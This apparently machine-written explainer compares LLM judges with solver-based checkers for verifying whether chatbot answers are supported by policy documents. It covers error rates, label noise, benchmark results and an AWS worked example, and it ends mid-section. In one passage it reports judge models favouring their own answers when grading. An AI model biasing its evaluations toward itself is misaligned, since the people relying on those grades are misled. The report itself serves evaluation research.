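# LLM judges in place of formal checking of answers against documents: how reliable they are and where they err

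## What it means to check an answer against a document

Many organisations now let a language model answer questions about their own rules, such as whether a ticket qualifies for a refund or how much leave a new employee gets. The model receives the question and the relevant document, with instructions to answer only from that document. It may still fill a gap from its training data or miss an exception deep in the document, and the resulting answer usually reads as smoothly as a correct one. Few organisations have the staff to check every reply by hand, so developers add an automatic checker.

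Two kinds of checker are in use. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to rule on another model's answer. A formal checker translates the document and the answer into logic, then uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of statements can all be true together, to work out whether the answer follows from the document. A judge is quick to set up and can handle ordinary prose. A formal checker produces a proof, but the proof depends on a translation done mostly by language models. Whether a judge can replace a formal checker depends on what counts as an error.

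### Grounded and true

Both kinds of checker test for groundedness. An answer is grounded if the document supports everything it claims, whether or not those claims are true. Suppose a library leaflet lists a late fee of 20 cents a day, but the library raised the fee to 30 cents last month without reprinting the leaflet. The answer "20 cents" is grounded but false, and a checker that has only the leaflet should reject the correct answer, "30 cents", as ungrounded. Whoever maintains the leaflet is responsible for its accuracy. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) also separates groundedness from truth, for the practical reason that checking support takes only the answer and the evidence, while truth lies outside the model. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for judges, accordingly requires an answering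 model to follow its documents even where they contradict what it learned in training.

"Supports" is harder to define. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a simple test in which a source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary hearer would agree to "According to P, s". Their main example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, though the hearer has to work out his age from the two dates. Their harder case is a text listing the running times of three films, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The addition is easy, but the hearer also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy, and not every hearer does.

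Checkers in use differ in how strictly the document must support an answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a strict standard that treats each sentence as one claim and requires the source to entail all of it, meaning that the claim cannot be false if the source is true. For the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about *Titanic*, the service finds no support, although the part about Winslet is right. The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) is looser. It counts reasonable inferences as grounded and instructs the judge to skip most negative claims, on the ground that an absence cannot be verified claim by claim. That may be adequate for a conversation about an encyclopedia article, but with a policy document it would leave important answers unchecked, since a negative claim such as "you do not need a permit" is quite often the entire answer.

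Checking an answer also requires a rule for how many ungrounded claims make it fail. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fail the whole answer for a single ungrounded claim, which puts longer answers at greater risk of failing. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares memory systems for AI agents and finds that part of the difference in groundedness is associated with answer length. Two of the systems made about five or six factual claims per answer, while two others made between two and three. An answer can match the reference answer exactly and still fail because of an ungrounded remark added at the end.

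A short answer can be fully supported by the document and still leave out what the question asked for. Jacovi and colleagues give the example "Wind energy is good because it's renewable and clean ..." It is fully grounded in a long report on wind energy, but they disqualify it separately for not answering the question. Muller and colleagues also treat missing information separately from unsupported claims. In answers about policies the two problems overlap, because leaving out a condition can change what the answer claims.

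### What a judge does

The judge receives the question, the document, the answer and a prompt that sets the standard, and returns a verdict with reasons. Microsoft's *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, a typical example, outputs "yes" or "no" and a rationale that lists the supported and unsupported statements, with quotations from the source. The rationale helps a human reviewer find the relevant passage. But the rationale is also generated text, and a second run on the same input may produce a different verdict.

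A judge can rule on the answer as a whole or claim by claim. Jacovi and colleagues have a prompt for judging the whole answer as "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", and another for giving each sentence one of four labels. If the source describes apples as red fruits and bananas as yellow ones, then "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

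The choice of prompt greatly affects the results. With the whole-answer prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 94% of the answers that human annotators had marked as ungrounded. It accepted 53% with a sentence-by-sentence prompt, and 32% with a version that also demanded strictness. The share of good answers it wrongly rejected rose from 1% to 12% to 17%. GPT-4o is an old model and these rates are out of date, but the model was the same in each case, so the prompt alone caused the differences.

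Splitting an answer can remove context needed to check it. Rashkin and colleagues point out that "He was 25 years old" can't be interpreted without the conversation, which shows who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Splitting can also put a rule and its exception in separate sentences, each of which seems fine when read alone.

### What a formal checker does

Take an invented house rule. A tenant gets a parking permit if the tenant has lived in the building for at least six months and owes no rent; nobody else gets one. A formal checker needs three variables for this: *months*, a number, and *owesRent* and *permit*, each true or false. The rule becomes

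permit ↔ (months ≥ 6 ∧ ¬owesRent)

which reads: *permit* is true exactly when *months* is at least six and *owesRent* is false. A language model then translates the answer into premises (the facts it takes as given, often from the question) and a conclusion.

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) built such a checker at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the verdicts follow their definitions in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The answer is valid if the rules and premises together entail the conclusion, invalid if they entail the opposite, and satisfiable if they entail neither. If the premises already contradict the rules, the verdict is "impossible". A solver can test entailment by searching for values that make the rules, the premises and the *opposite* of the conclusion all true. If no such values exist, the conclusion has to hold. A second search,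 with the conclusion itself, shows whether the answer could be true at all.

| Answer | Can the conclusion be false? | Can it be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have lived here eight months and owe no rent, so you get a permit." | no | yes | valid |
| "You have lived here two months, so you get a permit." | yes | no | invalid |
| "You have lived here eight months, so you get a permit." | yes, if the tenant owes rent | yes, if the tenant owes none | satisfiable |

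The third answer lacks a condition, so it is neither right nor wrong as it stands: it is right for a tenant who has paid up and wrong for one in arrears. The solver's two sets of values differ in *owesRent*, so a developer can see what to add. Bayless and colleagues accept only valid answers, so they reject this one, which the document does not support as written. A charitable reader would probably accept it, assuming that most tenants pay their rent. An LLM judge may do the same unless its prompt rules that out. In the prompt for their comparison, Bayless and colleagues do ask about conditions, exceptions or edge cases that the answer omits.

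The solver proves that its verdict follows from the formulas, so anyone who accepts the formulas has to accept the verdict. As Bayless and colleagues note, a third party can also derive the verdict again with a separate theorem prover. LLM judges offer no comparable proof or independent check of their verdicts.

The proof does not show that the formulas match the text. If the translating model writes "months > 6" where the rule has "at least six months", the solver will produce a valid proof that a tenant of exactly six months gets no permit. If the model leaves out "nobody else gets one" and writes a one-way rule, the two conditions become enough for a permit but not necessary, and the second answer in the table changes from invalid to satisfiable. Real policies often leave that clause unwritten, and the translator has to guess whether the drafters meant it.

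Formulas can also be correct but incomplete. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a valid result covers only what the variables capture. Its example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may be found valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, each variable's plain-language description affects translation accuracy more than anything else.

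Both methods use a language model to read the text, but a judge rereads the rules for every answer, while a formal checker needs them translated only once. A person can inspect and correct that translation before anyone relies on it. After that, only each new answer has to be translated.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a judge checks 100 answers, of which the document supports 80. It accepts 72 of the supported answers and 4 of the 20 unsupported ones. Those 4 are false approvals, and the false approval rate is their share of the unsupported answers, 4/20 or 20%. The 8 supported answers it rejects are false rejections, and the false rejection rate is their share of the supported answers, 8/80 or 10%. Recall is the share of supported answers that the judge accepts, 72/80 or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that the document supports, 72/76 or about 94.7%. The soundness rate,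 the measure Bayless and colleagues put first, is one minus the share of *all* checked answers that are false approvals, 1 − 4/100 or 96%.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge and the true labels agree on 88 answers. A judge that accepted 76% of answers at random would agree with labels that are 80% positive in 0.76 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.20 = 65.6% of cases. Kappa is the judge's agreement above this chance level, divided by the largest possible agreement above it: (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65.

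Now keep the judge exactly as it is and change only the number of unsupported answers in the hundred.

| | 10 unsupported | 20 unsupported | 50 unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported: accepted / rejected | 81 / 9 | 72 / 8 | 45 / 5 |
| Unsupported: accepted / rejected | 2 / 8 | 4 / 16 | 10 / 40 |
| False approval rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 97.6% | 94.7% | 81.8% |
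| Soundness rate | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

As bad answers become more common, precision and the soundness rate fall, while kappa happens to rise over the same range, even though the judge hasn't changed. The soundness rate is one minus the product of the false approval rate and the share of bad answers, so a figure of 99% means little without that share. In the main test set of Bayless and colleagues, 173 of 522 answers were not valid, and 99% soundness there requires a false approval rate of about 3%. If only 5 in 100 answers were bad, the mediocre judge in the table would also reach 99%. If 1 in 100 were bad, so would a judge that accepts everything. A checker that rejects everything scores 100%, so the soundness rate should be reported together with recall.

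Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is misleading in the same way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports a test of candidate judges on 320 answers with human labels, most of them grounded. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the older of two prompts, had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but its published precision and recall imply that it accepted 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. A judge that accepted all 320 answers would have scored 78.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5, with the newer prompt, scored 71.6%. It accepted only 22 of the 68 ungrounded answers, but rejected 69 good ones where Gemini had rejected 3. Which judge is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but accuracy counts both kinds equally. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the same bias toward acceptance in judges of programming feedback, which recognised over 96% of the valid outputs but under 25% of the invalid ones.

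Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the share of correct verdicts within each class, which gives the judge in the table 85% in all three columns. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 items are violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 clean items, while judge B missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, but judge A has the higher balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is a sound way to pick a judge for comparing models, but it is less suitable as a standard for a guardrail because it gives the two error rates equal weight. An airline may well mind a wrongly promised refund more than a good answer held back for review, so showing the two error rates side by side is more useful there.

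The terms "false approval" and "false rejection" also avoid the ambiguity of "false positive". Bayless and colleagues call a valid answer "positive", so their false positives are false approvals. In the violation case of Collot and colleagues, the violation is the positive class, so a false positive is a false rejection. Precision also differs, because it is the share of approved answers that are valid under the first definition and the share of rejected answers that are violations under the second.

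A judge's errors also distort estimates of how good a chatbot is. If 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are supported, the judge in the table approves 76, and if 50 are supported, it approves 55. For this judge, the raw approval share is too low when more than two thirds of the answers are supported and too high when fewer are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a correction from the statistics of medical testing, which subtracts the false approval rate from the approval share and divides the result by recall minus the false approval rate. For the first chatbot, this gives (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80, the true share. Both recall and the false approval rate have to be measured on answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labelled answers are needed to get the uncertainty interval under ten percentage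 points when a somewhat weaker judge, with a false approval rate of 30%, approves 30% of the answers it sees.

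## Summaries and reports: how well judges agree with people

Correcting a judge's figures requires answers that people have labelled. Most of these labels are for documents that mainly state facts, such as news stories, encyclopedia entries and research reports. Judges should also do best on these documents, because checking a detail such as a date in a summary means finding the right passage and comparing the two, and rarely requires working out whether a condition applies. Judges and people still disagree often, partly because of mistakes in the human labels.

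### The FACTS Grounding procedure

FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard from Google, ranks models by how closely their long answers keep to a given document. Jacovi and colleagues built it from 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About 29% of the requests are medical and 22% legal. But the writers were told to avoid requests that need expert knowledge or logical reasoning, so models mostly search or summarise the legal documents and seldom have to apply them to a case.

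The first version, from December 2024, used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge accepted or rejected every answer, and a model's published score was the average of the shares the three judges accepted. An answer that all three judges found unresponsive to the request counted as wrong, which lowered scores by one to five points.

Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own answers, here by 3.23% on average. On the public half of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked its own answers first among nine models, while the other two judges ranked Claude's answers fourth. On the private half, Claude ranked its own answers fourth, so a single judge's ranking can also shift with the sample.

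Averaging across judges reduces the effect of favouritism, but it doesn't help if all the judges are lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts per judge on 402 labelled answers and kept each judge's best prompt. Even with those prompts, the judges accepted between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers.

The current version, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* introduced in December 2025, keeps the requests but has two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly modified prompt. These are their errors on the 320 labelled answers from the earlier comparison of judges:

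| Judge and prompt | Ungrounded answers accepted (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, old prompt | 49 | 18 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 22 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 35 | 42 |

With the new prompt, GPT-5 is much stricter and rejects more than a quarter of the good answers. Google's researchers chose the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A judge that accepted all 320 answers would have a macro-F1 of 44. The two chosen judges score about 65, but their F1 scores for ungrounded answers are only 46 and 50.

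These errors carry over into the published scores. With the new prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts 77% of the 320 answers and GPT-5 accepts 64%, an average of 70%, whereas people labeled 79% as grounded. In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led the leaderboard with 76.17%. Such a score is safer to use for ranking models than for estimating the share of their answers that are grounded. The average also doesn't settle whether a single answer is grounded when the two judges disagree, which a company checking its chatbot's replies needs to know. Researchers have nevertheless used the FACTS prompts as baselines for policy questions.

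### Errors in the human labels

All of these rates depend on the human labels being correct. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how far such labels can be trusted. They drew 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 public benchmarks, in fields from news to medicine and law. They tested 12 LLMs and MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, on whether the document supports the statement. The label was wrong in 117 pairs (6.7%), and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, about 16% in total.

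Many of the ambiguous pairs depend on how much the reader may infer. One statement mentions the "Red Devils" where the document has only "United". A model that links the nickname to Manchester United marks the statement as supported, but an annotator who doesn't follow football may not. Other pairs depend on rounding, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3, or on a document that never gives a person's full name.

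Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the original benchmarks. Before the inspection, an LLM had already discarded about 42% of the candidate statements as unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. Chatbots often write such sentences, and a judge in daily use has to rule on them.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous pairs changed the ranking. These are the top five models before the cleaning, when prompted without examples:

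| Model | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | Rank before → after | Macro-F1 on ambiguous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 | 11.1 |

A small specialised model that had seemed better than o1 fell behind it and two others. All of these models are old now, but label errors in a test set can still easily outweigh a gap of three or four points between judges.

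The cleaning itself relied on LLM judges. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) first gave a verdict and their reasoning on every pair. At least one contradicted the human label in 40% of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini then graded the reasoning in those cases, using separate prompts to check whether it covered every part of the statement, whether it matched its own verdict and whether each step was sound. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 pairs with reasoning that passed all three checks, and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable.

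This procedure favours LLM judges in at least two ways. First, the reviewers saw a wrong label only if a model disagreed with it, so every correction moved a label toward some model's verdict. They never saw mistakes that the label and all four models shared. Second, the reviewers read the model's argument before deciding, and a fluent argument can persuade. They still rejected the argument in 68 of the 344 cases and recorded these as model errors.

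Seo and colleagues left the four detecting models out of the ranking to limit the bias, but whether the remaining LLMs gained unfairly is less clear. Those in the table gained 10 to 13 points, while MiniCheck gained 8. Claude and Qwen, which have no close relative among the four detectors, gained about as much as o1 and Llama, which do. So there is little sign that models benefited from having a close relative among the detectors, but general-purpose LLMs as a group may still have benefited, since they tend to read a statement in similar ways. Reviewing a random sample of the other 1,405 pairs, with the models' reasoning hidden, would help to settle this. Seo and colleagues did not review every pair because preliminary experiments suggested that few problems remained in the rest.

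The very low scores on the ambiguous pairs partly reflect how the pairs were selected. A pair could only enter this set if a model had contradicted its label, so similar models were likely to contradict it too. Seo and colleagues suspect that the scores are low because the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. A better sign of real ambiguity is that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85% of the clean pairs but only 69% of the ambiguous ones.

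In 32 of the 68 model errors on factual text, by the published percentages, the judge overlooked a fine detail of the statement. In another 25 it misread the evidence, and 5 were numerical errors. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved nearly every model and raised o1 to 88.7, the top score. The examples also made judges more cautious where the text was unclear. In the four main groups of ambiguous pairs, the share of statements GPT-4o accepted fell from 83–91% to 56–67%.

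Labels for whole summaries can be wrong for another reason. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of it is right, even though the strict rule is that one unsupported sentence fails the whole text. Few benchmarks have human labels for single sentences, so they had five small or mid-sized open-weight LLMs judge each sentence, then combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the result 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two supported sentences out of three gets 0.67. If people apply the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum.

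That inference only works if the judges are accurate enough, because a single mistake can change the minimum. A judge that wrongly flagged 10% of good sentences, independently of one another, would pass a flawless eight-sentence summary only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Zhang and colleagues calculated how much error the comparison tolerates on each benchmark. An annotator then labelled 492 sentences without seeing the judges' verdicts. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, on up to 29%. All five judges stayed within the tolerated error.

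The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five judges on the other two. No correlation exceeded 0.47, so neither rule describes the labels very well. The re-reading of individual sentences is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged and found 61 unsupported. Some of the errors were scraps of website navigation left in the text, which reflect careless data collection more than lenient readers.

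Seo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their cleaning cut the number of "unsupported" labels from about 870 to 693 and slightly raised the number of "supported" ones, so the original labels had mostly been too strict. Both findings can be right, because an annotator checking single statements, as in Seo and colleagues' data, can easily reject a paraphrase for lack of background knowledge, while a reader checking whole summaries, as in Zhang and colleagues' data, can easily miss one bad sentence. Zhang and colleagues also re-read only summaries that people had accepted, so they could only find labels that were too lenient. Seo and colleagues used LLMs that tended to label statements as supported, so most of the labels they questioned were rejections.

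High agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge of long answers is good. A judge that accepts answers in which one sentence in ten is bad will agree well with annotators who do the same. In the FACTS test, GPT-5 rejected 69 answers that the human raters accepted, and some of these may contain an error that the raters missed. Finding out how many would require checking the answers sentence by sentence.

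Tests built around known errors avoid part of this problem. Muller and colleagues wrote 144 small cases, each with a known correct result and many with a single subtle flaw. They ran RAGAS, a popular evaluation toolkit, on these cases with GPT-4 as the judge. RAGAS scores had correlated well with human judgement in earlier work, but the toolkit failed many of the cases.

### Absent from the text or contradicted by it

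Judges and human annotators sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. The faithfulness standard is groundedness, with the reference as the document. Under a factual-correctness standard, an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. A correct answer that adds something true but missing from the reference therefore fails the faithfulness standard and passes the factual-correctness standard.

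The human annotators applied the factual standard, and in a subset of 300 answers two of them agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Valjakka and colleagues gave the judges a prompt for each standard. Adding up their counts over the three models that wrote the answers gives:

| Judge | Prompt | Correct answers rejected (of 499) | Wrong answers accepted (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | faithfulness | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
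| GPT-5.4 | factual | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| GPT-5-mini | faithfulness | 255 (51%) | 15 (4%) |
| GPT-5-mini | factual | 58 (12%) | 66 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | faithfulness | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factual | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the correct answers. When Valjakka and colleagues cut the elaborations from a set of answers, the share of correct answers rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. In another experiment, they varied the prompt's standard and layout separately for GPT-5-mini, and only the standard made a detectable difference to rejections.

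When the task is to check answers against a document, the table's results have to be interpreted the opposite way. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the right goal when a model answers from supplied text. By that standard, many of the 381 rejections would be correct, because the reference doesn't contain what the answer added. Suppose the library leaflet gives only the late fee, and the chatbot adds that fines stop once the book is back. That is probably true, but the leaflet doesn't support it. A formal checker is designed to label contradicted claims invalid and merely unsupported ones satisfiable, whereas an LLM judge makes that distinction only if prompted to.

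The table also shows that two strong models can respond very differently to the same instruction. Given the faithfulness prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 behaved almost as if it had the factual one. That makes it the better judge of general knowledge here, but perhaps the worse one for a policy document, where the checker should catch even additions that sound true. Valjakka and colleagues didn't label the answers for faithfulness, so their data can't confirm this. A developer who changes the judge model should measure the error rates again, even if the prompt stays the same.

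### Judges from 2026

More recent models do better, though still on short inputs. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn small sets of database entries about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences in four languages. Some entries were true, some had names or dates replaced with wrong ones, and some were about invented things. The researchers and several LLM judges each scored a sample of the sentences from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the entries. The researchers used 540 sentences to tune the judge prompt and set aside another 108.

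The table shows weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, tuning set | Same score as people | Within one point | Weighted kappa, held-out set | Same score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 67.6% | 89.4% | 0.755 | 70.4% |
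| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 66.7% | 88.7% | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 65.7% | 88.3% | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 65.4% | 87.6% | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 54.8% | 80.9% | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The first four performed about equally well on the held-out sentences, giving the same score as people on 75 to 77 of the 108. DeepSeek matched people's scores on only 52, although the researchers had used it to tune the prompt. Its agreement with people was much lower on these sentences than on the tuning set, probably because the prompt fitted that set too closely. Anyone who tunes a judge prompt to match a set of labels should therefore test it on labels not used for tuning.

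Even a judge that agrees well with people overall can be biased. Kimi K3 was more lenient when the data matched the real world: it scored sentences 0.35 points higher than people did when the data were true, but only 0.16 points higher when someone had swapped in false details. That difference of about 0.19 is small on a five-point scale, but it is several times the effect the study set out to measure. With Kimi as judge, the models scored 0.05 points lower for faithfulness on false data than on true data. With DeepSeek as judge, the gap was 0.18. A team that had used only DeepSeek would have concluded that models follow data less faithfully when the data conflict with what they have learned, though much of that gap came from the judge. The same bias could matter for an organisation whose rules depart from common practice, since a judge may be less even-handed when the rules are unusual.

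### Six grades of truth

Policy reports are harder material than database entries because they mix findings with inferences and opinions. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2026) presents a benchmark of claims about such reports, built with AI help that needed substantial human correction. The LLM systems under test had to place each claim in one of six categories of truthfulness, rather than call it true or false. The finer scale was meant to show how systems handle unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

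Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%, so the systems misclassified about half of the claims. They still did much better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time if the six categories were equally common. Abdurahaman and colleagues describe the systems as baseline configurations and the results as preliminary, and recommend trying newer reasoning models.

A judge with a six-way accuracy of about 50% may be wrong less than half the time on a yes-or-no decision, because some mix-ups between categories don't change the verdict. For example, mistaking a partly inaccurate claim for an unsupported one doesn't matter if the checker rejects both. But if the judge mistakes an unsupported claim for a reasonable inference, the checker may accept an answer that the document doesn't support.

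## Government benefit and visa rules: judges against a solver

A government page about a benefit or visa has fewer facts to look up than a news story but many more conditions. The right answer depends on which conditions the person asking meets, so a solver should have its best chance of beating LLM judges here. Bayless and colleagues compared the two using Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a checker that AWS sells to companies that run chatbots. Nearly all of the researchers work at AWS, which is a reason to examine their figures closely. Their paper has two versions, one from November 2025 and one from 2026 with a newer judge model. CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, lists the 2026 version among the industrial experience reports in its *Accepted Papers*.

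### From a web page to a verdict

ARc translates the document once, before any question is asked. Language models lose track of details in long texts, so ARc splits the document into short passages, and a model translates each one into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so "if x, then y" becomes (=> x y). For each passage, the model declares the variables it needs, describes them in plain words and writes the rules. If the result contains an error, such as a syntax error, the model receives the error and tries again.

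ARc then has to join the passages, which may use different names for the same thing or the same name for different things. It turns the variables into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, merges variables whose vectors are close together, and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning. A wrong or missed merge could separate a condition from its rule without causing a syntax error. From one 274-page document, ARc produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. In the main comparison, nobody reviewed or corrected the rules.

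The second stage runs for every answer. Three models independently translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the variables from the first stage. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise *totalAdmissionFund* ≥ 50 and the conclusion *isEntryAllowed*. The solver compares the translations by meaning, so two formulas can match even if they are written differently.

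Each pair of premise and conclusion gets a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that imply "if the premise holds, so does the conclusion" without contradicting the premise. If two models translate the conclusion as "entry is not allowed" and the third translates it as "entry is allowed", ARc keeps both pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, ARc returns "translation ambiguous" for any score below 3/3 and doesn't approve the answer. If the score is 3/3, the solver tests the pair against the rules and returns valid, invalid, satisfiable or impossible.

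Agreement among the three models suggests that they understood the answer the same way, but it can't reveal a mistake in the rules, because all three use the same rules and variables. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, cites earlier findings that formalisations written by LLMs are often incomplete or inconsistent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a check that also works for rules. A model translates a rule into logic, back into ordinary language, and into logic again. A solver then compares the two formal versions, and any mismatch helps to locate the step that failed. If the versions match, that is evidence of a faithful translation, though a model could make the same mistake twice.

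### A park ticket for $35.40

Bayless and colleagues explain ARc with an invented price list for a park. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone with a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the "final admission" in credits worth a dollar each, which the park sells in blocks of five for $3. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and a chatbot says no.

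| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash + $9 for credits = $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor loses part of the discount by using credits, but gets $15 of admission for $9. The visitor can get in only with exactly 15 credits, which leaves six cents to spare. Each block of credits saves $2 before tax, so ten credits leave a total of $37.54, which is too high. Twenty credits would be more than half of the fee.

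Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 with reasoning switched on, judged the chatbot's answer valid. Both calculated $35.75 correctly and mentioned the credits. Sonnet dismissed them because of the smaller discount and the cost of buying them, and Opus wrote that the smaller discount made the visit more expensive. Neither worked out the total. A reviewer skimming these rationales would probably be satisfied, because they appear to cover everything. Both models are old, and AWS chose the example, so we can't tell from it how often judges make this mistake.

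ARc judged the chatbot's answer "satisfiable" and gave one scenario in which the visitor uses credits and gets in, and another in which the visitor doesn't use them and stays out. Most people would call the answer wrong, because "Can I visit the park?" asks whether there is any way to do it. ARc's logic has no quantifiers, so it can't directly express "there is some number of credits for which..." and leaves the number open, as it would an unstated fact about the visitor. A guardrail rejects the answer whether the verdict is "satisfiable" or wrong.

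The verdict depends on how the tax rule is read. Bayless and colleagues tax what the visitor spends, including the $9 for credits. If the tax applies to the $38.125 admission fee instead, it is $3.81 and the total is $35.94. Neither way of paying then fits the budget, and the chatbot is right. But if "final admission" also means the fee including tax, the limit on credits rises to just under $21. The visitor can then use 20 credits and pay $33.94, and the chatbot is wrong again. A solver can prove the result under any of these readings, but the price list doesn't specify which is correct, so only the park can settle that.

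In the published output, the variable *finalAdmissionFee* includes the tax in the scenario without credits (35.75) but not in the scenario with credits (38.125). In the second scenario, the formulas seem to take the tax out of the budget instead, since $35.40 divided by 1.1, minus $9 for the credits, gives the $23.18 that the solver lists as cash. The verdict is still correct under the AWS reading, but a person reviewing the rules would struggle to say what the variable stands for.

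### Real questions with altered answers

The test questions come from the dataset in *Conditional QA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), which is based on 652 pages of the UK government's website, on subjects such as visitor visas and penalties for driving offences. The pages average about 1,400 tokens, and the longest has over 9,000. People living in the UK saw a page's table of contents and opening section, then described a situation and asked a question about it. They didn't know the answers, so their descriptions include irrelevant details and omit relevant ones, as real enquiries do. Other workers, whom the researchers trained individually, read the full page, wrote the answers and marked any condition that an answer depended on but the description didn't settle.

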